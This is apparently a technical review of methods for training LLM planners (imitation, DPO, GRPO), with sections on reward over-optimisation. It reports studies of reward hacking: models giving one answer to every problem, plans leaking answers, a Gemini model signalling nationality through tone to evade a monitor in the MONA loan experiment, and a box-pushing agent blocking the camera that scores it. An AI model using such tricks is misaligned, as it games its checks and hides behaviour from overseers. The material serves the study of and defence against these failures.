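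Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared random and repeated errors in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Each training step adds up the adjustments from many problems. With 256 problems, errors of equal size add up to about 16 times one error if they are unrelated, because they partly cancel, and to 256 times if they share a direction. Flipping up to 30 per cent of the correct-or-wrong labels at random made the expected step smaller but left its direction intact. Flipping the same share by a rule that targeted the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones destroyed the direction.

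Fine-tuning on filtered plans also adds up adjustments from many examples, so the same reasoning should apply. But random noise can produce a shared error if the filter consistently favours one type of plan, as it did with the gambles in the A and B example.

### ReST's rewards and human ratings

In the ReST experiments on translation, the reward kept rising with more Grow steps, but human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6, were best after one step. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that the reward model became less reliable as the translations moved away from those of the original model.

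The reward model was least consistent on poor translations. Its scores varied widely among those that people rated 3 or lower, perhaps because it had learned mainly from good ones. When the researchers drew 200 translations per sentence from a ReST model and kept the best, the reward reached its maximum and exceeded that of the human reference translations. Once the reward is at its maximum, it can't be used to distinguish a better translation from a worse one.

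Before training, the researchers tested the reward model with what they called unit tests, using shuffled and repeated sentences. Even the most robust model available to them sometimes gave a translation, good or bad, a higher reward when they repeated the sentence.

ReST kept its BLEU score while online reinforcement learning lost nearly 8 points. This is only weak evidence that ReST avoids raising the score without improving the answer, because human raters still preferred the results of stopping after one Grow step.

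Gulcehre and colleagues propose using human ratings of the latest outputs to retrain ReST's reward model between Grow steps, but they did not test this. A variant of ReST with a penalty for moving away from the earlier model earned high human ratings. A developer who trains a planner over several rounds could also collect some human ratings of the answers after each round.

### Training on majority votes

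Over-optimisation is easiest to see when the model scores its own answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without using correct answers as labels. At each step, the model answered each of 16 mathematics problems 32 times. Every response that gave the most common answer to its problem earned a reward of 1.

They trained the model separately on each of three collections: 12,000 problems from MATH, 17,398 from a harder set named DAPO, and 919 from past rounds of the American competition AIME. They then tested it on other competition problems. With each collection, accuracy peaked at about double the base model's. With MATH and AIME, the peak matched the one reached by training with correct answers.

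On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75 per cent of the final level reached by training with correct answers, and then collapsed. As it collapsed, the reward jumped and the model moved sharply away from the base model. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This is the easiest way to earn full reward, since identical answers always agree. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data led to a similar collapse. A small KL penalty, applied throughout, did not prevent it.

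Other researchers have seen the same failure. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes models that reason correctly and then give 0 as the final answer. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered 0 and received full reward. It also received full reward for answering 0 to a question about the top speed of a wheel.

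Wilson and colleagues help explain why training on majority votes works at first. Early in training, wrong majority answers differ from problem to problem, so their effects largely cancel. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, yet the combined training step still raised the expected true reward on 82 per cent of them. Once the model gives the same answer to every problem, the errors no longer cancel.

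Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** A labelled sample of 1 per cent of DAPO was enough to find a stopping point close to the peak on every test.
- **Fixing the labels.** They took majority votes from the base model once and kept them for the whole run. Training remained stable and reached about the same accuracy.
- **Using easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO avoided the collapse for three passes through the data. The base model's own agreement rate was good enough to select these problems, so this remedy needs no correct answers.

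*Co-rewarding* uses two phrasings of each question and takes the label for one phrasing from the answers to the other. This made training more stable, while just adding the rephrased questions to the data did not.

The planner can't change a fixed scorer such as ICAT, just as it can't change the fixed labels. Using each new planner to score the next round's answers would remove that protection. But a fixed scorer, like ReST's reward model, can still have errors for the planner to exploit.

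### ICAT as both filter and yardstick

Salemi and colleagues use ICAT both to select the training plans and to measure how much the planner improved. The test questions are separate from the training questions, so memorised plans don't explain the gain. But a planning habit that raises the ICAT score without improving the answer would carry over to new questions just as well as a useful one.

Using Llama 3.1 for scoring and Gemma 2 for planning doesn't prevent Gemma 2 from learning plans that raise the score without improving the answer, because Llama 3.1's scores still determine which plans it learns from.

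The best independent evidence comes from a small human study in which two annotators compared the full system's answers to 50 ANTIQUE questions with those of a Gemma 2 model that used retrieval but no plan. Salemi and colleagues had self-trained the Gemma 2 model on its own best answers.

| Criterion | Preferred the full system | Preferred the baseline | Tie |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coverage | 64% | 26% | 10% |
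| Factual accuracy | 35% | 9% | 56% |
| Overall quality | 63% | 29% | 8% |

The annotators agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The overall lead of 34 points is about 2.7 times its standard error, even if the two annotators' judgements on each question count as one. The preferences also fit the ICAT scores, which are much higher for the full system on coverage but only slightly higher on factuality. ICAT therefore seems to identify the better system when two systems differ a lot.

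The study doesn't isolate the effect of training the planner. The full system also samples several plans, edits the answers and picks one, and an untrained planner with those additions might have won by as much. Editing adds headings and lists to some answers, and annotators may like this formatting regardless of the content.

A direct test would be to show people two answers from the same executor, one using the untrained planner's plan and one using the trained planner's, and ask which is better. With 50 questions and few ties, one planner's lead over the other would have to be about 28 points to equal two standard errors. For a lead of 10 points, or 55 per cent against 45, the test would need about 400 questions.

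### Failures peculiar to plans

Because another model carries out the plan, a planner can also raise the score in ways that have little to do with planning.

#### A plan that contains the answer

*Learning to Plan Before Answering* (Zhang, Sung and colleagues, 2025) introduces LEPA, a self-training method in which one model writes a general plan and then a solution that follows it. If the solution is wrong, the model sees the plan, the failed solution and the correct answer. It considers what went wrong and writes a new plan, up to four times. Successful plans and their solutions go into the training set.

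The model could copy the correct answer into the new plan. The next solution would repeat that answer and pass the check, and the model would train on a plan that is useless for any other problem. Zhang and colleagues call this information bypassing. In their prompts, they therefore ask for general advice that would help with similar problems, and forbid the correct answer and calculations specific to the problem.

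In one example, the problem is to simplify √(15 − 6√6) + √(15 + 6√6). The first plan contains only vague advice to analyse the expression, and the model wrongly simplifies both roots to 3 + √6. The new plan is to simplify each root separately and watch the signs, and it doesn't reveal the answer. With this plan, the model simplifies the roots to 3 − √6 and 3 + √6, which add up to 6.

With Llama 3 8B, LEPA reached 30.2 per cent on MATH, compared with 28.2 for ReST, 27.2 for ReST-EM and 25.9 for STaR at its best. When the model revised its solutions directly, without a plan, accuracy was 24.3 per cent. This fits the concern about leaked answers, since STaR's hints also produced correct answers with faulty reasoning. But direct revision also loses the benefit of planning, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop came from leaks. Zhang and colleagues rely on the instruction alone and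 don't report how often plans violated it.

Plan-and-Refine's planner is never given a correct answer, so it can pass on only information it already has. The answering model reads the planner's reason for each aspect, so the planner could state facts there that the answering model then repeats without support from any retrieved document. ICAT penalises unsupported claims, but if the collection happens to contain those facts, the answer scores well even when the planner's searches found nothing.

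#### A plan the executor ignores

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that LEPA's solutions may not strictly follow their plans. If an executor ignores plans completely, scores differ only by chance, and the filter selects plans at random. More often, an executor probably follows some items and skips others. The skipped items stay in the training set, and a reader may wrongly think they shaped the answer.

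When an executor does poorly with a plan, the plan itself may be the problem. Du and colleagues' executor gained little from an untrained planner's plans but a great deal from well-informed ones. A developer should therefore try a few good handwritten plans before concluding that the executor ignores plans.

#### A plan that suits one executor

A plan can also work because its wording affects one model in an unusual way. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case with Gemini 1.5 Flash and invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time.

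Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to convey nationality through tone, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. A Welsh teacher whom the model should accept had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, and the rewrite presented these figures as a sign of low debt. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, the rewrite included a warning about an extremely low margin.

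In another version, a frozen model made the decision that determined the rewrite's score. The rewriting model still learned to signal nationality through tone, because the frozen model responded to tone. Similarly, freezing a planner's executor prevents the two models from developing a code together, but the planner can still learn which wording influences the executor.

This result came from many steps of reinforcement learning. One round of filtering is much less likely to produce a hidden signal, because the base model would have to write it by chance often enough for the filter to favour it. Each additional round gives a useful signal another chance to spread.

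### Testing whether a plan does its job

A developer can check for these failures by changing one part of the pipeline at a time and scoring the new answers.

| Test | Result that suggests a problem |
|---|---|
| Swap plans between similar questions | The score hardly falls, so the planner may be using a general template |
| Blank the plan | The score hardly falls, so the executor may be ignoring the plan |
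| Change the executor | The trained planner's advantage disappears, so its plans may suit only one model |
| Use a second metric | Only the training score rises, so the planner may be exploiting the scorer |
| Have people read the kept plans | The plans contain answers, padding or odd phrases that recur |

The swap should use similar questions. A plan about schools would retrieve useless documents for a question about engines, so a lower score would show only that the plan has to be on the right subject.

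In Plan-and-Refine, it is best to remove the plan's searches and its text in the prompt separately. One version keeps the planned searches but removes the aspects and reasons from the prompt. Another keeps the aspects and reasons but searches with only the original question. A third removes only the reasons, to check for facts that the planner has passed on directly.

The developer should run plans from both the untrained and the trained planner with a second executor from a different model family. If possible, one of the executors should be much weaker. A sudden large improvement in the weaker executor may mean that the plans contain the answers.

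The second metric should not share the first one's weaknesses. If another model replaced Llama 3.1 inside ICAT, the formula would still reward repeated claims. The TREC Web Track questions, with their human-written aspects, would make a better test. Salemi and colleagues tried only the untrained planner on them, but the planner trained on ANTIQUE could answer them without further training.

The scorer needs its own tests. Following ReST's unit tests, a developer could take 50 answers and repeat their claims in new words, add obvious facts, or shuffle the paragraphs. None of these changes should raise the score. These tests require no executor runs and are worth doing before the first round.

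Testing a plan takes one executor run per validation question, which is 243 runs for Plan-and-Refine. Twelve tests would take 2,916 runs, about 4 per cent of those in one training round.

Human readers should see a mix of kept and discarded plans, unlabeled. If they can't see why the kept plans scored higher, the higher scores may be due to luck, the executor or the scorer. They should then read the answers too, since a plan may work for a good reason that is hard to see in advance.

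### What a reviewer can learn from reading a plan

Some developers want people to review plans before a system acts on them. Training on downstream scores can make these reviews less informative, because it rewards a plan for its effect on the executor, even if a reader cannot see how the plan produces that effect.

Farquhar and colleagues propose a different way to train, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with the rewards that follow it. MONA credits a step only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval:

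reward for a step = immediate reward + approval

The overseer judges how useful each step is likely to be without seeing what happens next. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. It gains nothing from setting up a trick that would only work at a later step.

They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments:

- **Writing tests and code.** Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem, then code to pass them. A language model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training led to tests so simple that poor code could pass. With MONA, the model earned less reward in training but wrote better code, as measured by separate tests.
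- **Loan applications.** With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality. Changing the nationality in an application made no difference to its score, but greatly reduced the score of the ordinarily trained model.
- **A box-pushing game.** The program should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees this happen. A program that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then scored with both. The MONA version pushed in one box, as intended.

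Both methods used the same rewards in the programming and loan experiments, so the improvement came from withholding credit for later results. The loan experiment also gives a useful test for any planner, which is to change a detail that should not matter, such as the user's nationality, and see whether the results change.

MONA can lower performance because a model can't learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a brilliant move by the Go program AlphaGo that human experts at first took for a mistake. In the box-pushing game, poor approval made the program fail unless it could also learn from rewards several steps ahead, but looking further ahead eventually brought the cheating back. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit in a single step, such as writing code that prints the expected test results. In January 2025,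 the researchers considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended closer monitoring first.

To apply MONA to a planner, a developer would have a person or a model judge how useful each plan is likely to be, before the executor runs. The judge would have to be independent of the results, because one that learned to predict ICAT scores could learn to approve of the same tricks. Giving up the evidence of real search results is a large sacrifice for a question-answering system, where the likely harm is a padded answer. Approval makes more sense when a plan controls actions that are hard to undo.

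Adding a reviewer to the outcome filter is a weaker safeguard. Suppose a planner writes 1,000 plans, of which 30 are open exploits of the scorer, ten are hidden exploits that reviewers miss, and 960 are honest. All 40 exploits reach the score threshold, along with 48 honest plans. Without a review, 45 per cent of the kept plans are exploits. If a reviewer removes the 30 open exploits, the share falls to 17 per cent, and the remaining exploits are all hidden. Hidden exploits made up only 1 per cent of the original plans, so training on the kept plans makes hidden exploits much more common.

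The review still improves the training set, but it can't then also show that the trained planner is safe. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist an antibiotic. A developer should therefore keep at least one check out of the filter and use it only to decide whether to accept the new planner. For example, a second reviewer could read a sample of plans and answers in full.

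## Choosing between imitation, preference pairs and reinforcement learning

Top-percentile self-training is a form of imitation, in which the planner learns only from plans that pass the filter. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also learn from low-scoring plans. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse plans, and GRPO is the form of reinforcement learning that appeared in several earlier comparisons.

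### Learning from pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. Each training example contains two plans for the same question x, a better one p⁺ and a worse one p⁻. Training reduces

loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(p⁺ | x) / π_ref(p⁺ | x)) − log(π(p⁻ | x) / π_ref(p⁻ | x))])

Here π is the planner in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, β is a positive number and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Each ratio measures how much more or less likely the planner has become to write a plan. The loss falls as the better plan's ratio rises relative to the worse plan's.

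At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.5, doubling the better plan's probability and halving the worse plan's reduces the loss to 0.41. But the loss would also be 0.41 if the better plan's probability halved and the worse plan's fell to an eighth, because the loss depends only on the relative size of the two ratios. The lost probability would go to plans outside the pair, which the executor may never have tried. A developer should therefore check during training that the better plans are not becoming less probable.

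Thirty-two scored plans per question make 496 pairs, which need no new executor runs. The plans in many pairs will have nearly equal scores, so chance may decide which one counts as better. Plan-and-Refine's editing model trains only on pairs whose scores differ by at least 0.1, and a similar rule would suit pairs of plans.

### Weighting each plan against its group

Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in 2024. The planner writes a group of G plans for one question, and each plan's score r_i becomes an advantage:

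A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1 … r_G)) / std(r_1 … r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes plans with a positive advantage more likely and plans with a negative advantage less likely, by maximising

J(θ) = E[(1/G) Σ_i min(ρ_i · A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

ρ_i is the probability of the plan under the current planner divided by its probability under the planner that wrote it. In practice, the calculation runs token by token. The clip function limits ρ_i to a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, so that one batch of plans cannot change the planner too much. The last term is an optional penalty for moving away from the starting model. After each update or two, the new planner writes a new group of plans. This is on-policy sampling, meaning that the model trains on outputs from its current version.

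If four plans score 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, GRPO gives them advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 would give the same advantages, so GRPO can turn a trivial difference, or noise, into a full-sized update. When all the scores are equal, the advantages are zero and the question has no effect. With pass-or-fail scores, a single success among eight plans has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has −0.38.

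#### Where GRPO's benefit comes from

Xiong and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's benefit to dropping questions on which every answer is wrong, and little of it to dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Chaudhry found that a better choice of questions did not let imitation catch up with reinforcement learning. When filtered fine-tuning used only the counting problems that the base model sometimes solved, accuracy was 2.7 points lower than with the full mixed set.

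GRPO beat filtered fine-tuning by 8.4 to 10.9 points with all three of Chaudhry's training sets, even though Chaudhry searched for good settings only for fine-tuning. The gap was widest on the hardest third of the test problems, where the base model solved 29.0 per cent, the fine-tuned models 23.3 to 29.7 per cent and the GRPO models 40.7 to 58.0 per cent. Learning from failures and sampling more often could both explain GRPO's lead, and the experiment does not fully separate them.

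#### GRPO inside a pipeline

*In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies GRPO to a planner that chooses a tool at each turn. Separate frozen models run the tool, check whether the system has enough information and write the answer. A language model judges the answer right or wrong, and every planning decision in that run receives the same reward.

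Training the planner inside the running pipeline worked far better than fine-tuning it offline on traces from GPT-4o. The offline version copied a different model, so this result is not evidence against self-training.

### Two planner systems that use DPO

*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces EvalPlanner, a model that judges which of two responses to an instruction is better. The same model writes an evaluation plan, carries it out and gives a verdict.

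For each instruction, they sampled five plans and carried out each plan eight times, four for each order of the two responses. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on one correct output per instruction, then ran DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect outputs. For a second round of DPO, the updated model wrote new outputs for new instructions.

| Training | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---:|
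| None | 84.0% |
| Fine-tuning and one round of DPO, 5,000 examples | 92.3% |
| Fine-tuning and one round of DPO, 22,000 examples | 92.5% |
| Fine-tuning and two rounds of DPO, 22,000 examples | 93.9% |

As with ReST-EM, samples from an improved model helped more than extra samples from the old one. In a smaller experiment on mathematics instructions, fine-tuning alone raised accuracy from 84.0 to 86.8 per cent, and DPO raised it further to 90.5. DPO used many more of the sampled outputs, which may explain part of its benefit.

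EvalPlanner's results, however, provide little evidence about training plans. The published formula pairs a correct and an incorrect execution of the same plan, so the plan's probability appears in both halves of the DPO loss and cancels out. The model therefore learns only from the difference between the executions. Plans can still change, because the initial fine-tuning includes them and the same model writes and executes them. For a planner with a separate executor, each pair must contain two different plans.

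#### Ranking plans by an agent's success

*Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of different plans. Its system, SuperIgor, plays a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct turns an instruction such as "craft an iron pickaxe" into a list of steps, and a small neural network moves the character.

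Volovikova and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to train the network to follow the plans. Because the game is highly unpredictable, they then tested plans over 50 random seeds and ranked them by average success rate. They used DPO to train the planner to prefer the more successful plans, then trained the network again on the plans that the updated planner rated highest. They ran this cycle twice.

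| Version | Success rate on simple goals, cycle 1 | Cycle 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full system | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Without DPO | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Without initial fine-tuning | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The initial fine-tuning taught the planner to reproduce its first set of structured plans. Without this step, DPO did not prevent a sharp decline in the second cycle, which is a reason not to treat DPO as a replacement for fine-tuning.

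SuperIgor also directly compares DPO and GRPO on one planner. On validation instructions, the success rate was 0.11 with the original planner, 0.18 after GRPO and 0.21 after DPO. Volovikova and colleagues suggest that GRPO did worse because reward sizes vary between instructions. That explanation is incomplete, since GRPO already rescales the scores within each group. The difference between DPO and GRPO is also small enough that repeated training runs might reverse it.

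In another test, every version received the same amount of game training. Filtering the plans by reward gave a success rate of 0.34 on combined goals and 0.10 on new combinations, while DPO gave 0.36 and 0.17. The filter only changed which plans the network trained on, and the planner did not learn from them, so the test does not compare DPO with self-training.

### Rewards that pass through a frozen model

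In *Plan Your Travel and Travel with Your Plan*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025) used imitation to train the planner and reinforcement learning to train the executor. In their system, MAoP, the planner, called the strategist, lists the aspects of a trip to consider and writes short guidance on each. The executor follows this guidance to write the itinerary, which a reward model scores.

They trained the strategist by rejection sampling while the second model stayed frozen. The filter rejects a set of attempts only if all the itineraries score below a threshold, so it is much looser than a top-5-per-cent filter. They then trained the second model by rejection sampling and GRPO. They did not use reinforcement learning on the strategist because its rewards had to pass through a frozen model. They considered this hard to optimise, but report no experiment to support that view.

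The concern is reasonable because GRPO, although it doesn't need to send gradients through the executor, must learn from a score to which the executor adds noise. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (Qiao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the planner's reward rose more slowly and less steadily than the executor's for this reason. That planner still improved, as did the one Li, Zhang and colleagues trained, so a frozen executor can slow reinforcement learning without making it impractical.

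### Filtering before reinforcement learning

A developer can also use both methods in sequence. In *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, a planner trained only on filtered plans reached an average of 79.6. Adding reinforcement learning, with a reward for how much each plan helped an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B executor, raised this to 82.7. When the reward came from a version of the executor already trained as an agent, the average was only 80.0. An executor that often succeeds without help may be a poor test of a plan's quality.

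#### Making reinforcement learning possible

Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Plan Before Search* that some models could not learn to plan by reinforcement learning without this first stage. Their search agent uses a single model to split a question into smaller ones, search for documents on each, and summarise what it finds.

The same reward led to different failures:

- Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct started with very little variety in its outputs and never found useful plans.
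- Qwen3-4B-Base trained normally for about 50 steps, then became increasingly random. Its format broke down and the reward disappeared.
- Qwen2.5-3B-Base succeeded when it learned to summarise documents before learning to plan. In the opposite order, its training collapsed.

The researchers used the successful model to write plans and searches for the others. They kept runs with the correct format and answer, then favoured those with more searches, varied queries and fuller summaries. They also balanced the number of search steps, which left 4,500 examples. Every model trained on these examples before starting GRPO.

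Qwen2.5-3B-Base averaged 37.9 per cent accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks after fine-tuning and 43.0 per cent after GRPO. Across 12 models, the full method was on average 5.3 points more accurate on questions that need several searches than a method that summarises documents but does not plan.

Replacing the examples with 4,500 from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points on the three models tested. Later reinforcement learning also collapsed frequently for two of them. Qian and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the larger model's style and what a small model can reproduce. Most of the 12 models learned from another small model's runs, so the result is better evidence for training a model on examples it can reproduce than for training it only on its own runs.

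#### Choosing where to restart

Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *ReST-RL*, use a filter to choose the starting points for online training. Their models write programs, and the main reward is the share of test cases that a program passes. Each round works as follows:

1. Sample several programs for every problem.
2. Drop problems on which the rewards hardly vary, since GRPO would learn little from them.
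3. Take the highest-scoring program for a problem, provided it is good enough, and keep only its first j lines.
4. Run GRPO from both the original problem and these partial programs.

The chance of keeping j lines is proportional to α^(j−1), with α between 0 and 1, so short beginnings are more common. The model writes a new ending each time and is never trained to copy the old one. The filter therefore steers the model towards promising beginnings but still allows it to find a better solution.

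The table gives average scores for Qwen3-8B on six coding benchmarks. The untrained model scored 50.3 per cent. DAPO is a version of GRPO that keeps sampling until it has enough problems with varied rewards.

| Method | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---:|---:|
| ReST with DPO | 52.3% | 52.6% |
| GRPO | 56.6% | 59.0% |
| DAPO | 57.0% | 59.7% |
| GRPO with filtered restarts | 60.4% | 65.5% |

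Filtering problems and restarting from partial programs each helped on its own, and combining them helped most. The initial sampling also saved more compute than it used. With Llama-3-8B, 10,000 training steps took 1,752 GPU-hours in total with the new method, compared with 2,080 for plain GRPO. The new method reached a 9 per cent improvement after 71 hours, while plain GRPO took 207.

For a planner, the equivalent would be to keep the first two aspects of a good plan and have the planner write the other three. The benefit would probably be smaller, because plans are much shorter than programs and each new ending would still need a complete executor run.

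### Training the executor too

Qiao and colleagues train the two parts of a research agent one at a time. They first use GRPO to train the executor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to use search tools and follow plans from a frozen planner. They then freeze the executor and train the planner, Qwen3-8B. Answer correctness accounts for 90 per cent of the planner's reward, with most of the weight on the final answer and some on the answer before any revision of the plan. The remaining 10 per cent is for correct formatting and sensible decisions about when to revise.

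The trained 8-billion-parameter planner outperformed an untrained 32-billion-parameter planner by 2.4 points on seven image-and-text benchmarks and by 1.7 points on four text benchmarks. Both used the trained executor. Qiao and colleagues did not test the opposite order or an untrained executor, so the benefit of training the executor first is unknown. Despite the name "alternating", the executor and planner are each trained only once before the planner continues learning during use.

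Training both the planner and the actor, the model that carries out the planner's instructions, isn't always better than training only one. *Planner Matters!* (2026) compares three ways to apply reinforcement learning to the two models.

| Part trained | Amazon | Map | Courses | Recipes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Planner | 68.3% | 58.5% | 38.1% | 28.9% |
| Actor | 48.8% | 58.5% | 31.0% | 22.2% |
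| Both, with shared weights | 48.8% | 58.5% | 42.9% | 13.3% |

Training only the planner gave the best average, 48.5 per cent, compared with 40.9 for joint training. Separate models that take turns might avoid the problems of joint training, but would need roughly twice the compute to train. *Beyond Pipelines*, a 2025 survey, also favours training only the planner, because execution errors then affect learning less and because templates, rules or a frozen model can usually handle execution reliably.

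*PilotRL* (2025) reports the opposite result. Two separately trained models performed 5.63 per cent worse than a single model trained to plan and execute together, possibly because the separate models had not been trained with each other. During joint training, the planner's reward fell temporarily while overall performance kept rising, which the researchers interpret as the planner adapting to what the executor could do.

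SuperIgor shows why a developer should find out whether the planner or the game-playing network is weaker before training either one. With the planner fixed, the success rate levelled off at about 0.30, even when the network trained for three times as long, so further progress required better plans.

### How the methods compare

| | Top-percentile imitation | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor runs | One batch per round, which the developer can reuse | The same batch | New runs throughout training |
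| Use of failures | None | Worse plans lose ground to better ones | Below-average plans become less likely |
| On-policy sampling | Only at the start of each round | Only at the start of each round | Throughout |
| Main risk to stability | Memorising a small training set | Good plans becoming rarer along with bad ones | Sudden collapse |
| Effect on diversity | Removes most kinds of plan from the training data | Uncertain, since probability can move to untested plans | Often narrows the outputs, though a KL penalty can slow this |

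GRPO doesn't necessarily need more executor runs in total. Chaudhry's version used 64 samples in each of 300 steps, or 19,200 altogether. The 70,000 runs in Plan-and-Refine would be enough for nearly 1,100 such steps.

Waiting time is a bigger obstacle. A developer can run all the plans for one filtering round in parallel, but each GRPO step depends on the one before. If an executor takes 15 minutes to run a plan, 300 steps take at least 75 hours, however many machines are available. Trying a different setting also requires new runs.

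Most of the evidence on diversity comes from whole answers. In Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO made the model much more reliable without enabling it to solve more problems. Average accuracy at normal sampling temperature rose from 42.5 per cent to between 70.1 and 77.1. With 64 attempts, the base model solved 98.0 per cent of a 100-problem sample and the GRPO models solved 95.7 to 96.7, a difference that chance could explain.

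None of these studies compares top-percentile self-training, DPO and GRPO on the same planner with the same executor and budget. In the closest comparisons, DPO slightly outperformed GRPO in SuperIgor, but GRPO clearly outperformed DPO on programming. Plan-and-Refine would suit a fair test. One set of 70,000 scored plans could train both an imitation planner and a DPO planner, and GRPO could use 70,000 new runs.

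### Which method to use

Imitation is the sensible first choice when the executor is slow or expensive, or when the planner does not yet write plans in a usable format. It needs only ordinary fine-tuning, and the developer can read every example before training. It also works as a first stage before either of the other methods. If the planner almost never writes a good plan, the developer should first change the prompt or find better examples, because none of the three methods can easily reinforce plans that never appear.

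DPO is worth trying after imitation if the developer has kept all the scored plans, because only validation then needs extra executor runs. It suits cases where the score gaps between good and bad plans are clearly larger than the noise between repeated runs. If most gaps are smaller than that, the developer should average each plan's score over several runs before forming pairs. For another round, new pairs should come from the updated planner, as in EvalPlanner.

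GRPO makes sense when the executor runs in seconds, training questions are plentiful and imitation has stopped helping. Before starting, the developer should sample eight plans for each of a few dozen questions and check that the scores for each question differ by more than noise. The scorer also needs to be robust, because continuous training gives the planner many chances to exploit it. Qian and colleagues saw this when they directly rewarded word overlap between the plan and the model's later reasoning. By about step 90, the model was copying the plan word for word and its training score had fallen from 0.6 to 0.1. They prevented the collapse by capping the reward once the overlap passed a modest level.

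Retraining the executor is justified when it fails even with good handwritten plans or cannot use the tools those plans require. If good plans already work, training only the planner is cheaper and can help even a strong rented executor. Qiao and colleagues trained the planner and gave it a memory of past searches, which raised scores on LiveVQA, a test about images and recent events, by 8.9 points with GPT-5.4 as the executor and by 1.8 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

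If both the planner and the executor need training, the developer should usually train the executor first, because the planner's scores depend on it. A plan that failed with the old executor may succeed with the new one, so the developer must score the plans again before filtering or pairing them. For Plan-and-Refine, that would mean another 70,000 runs each time the executor changed.
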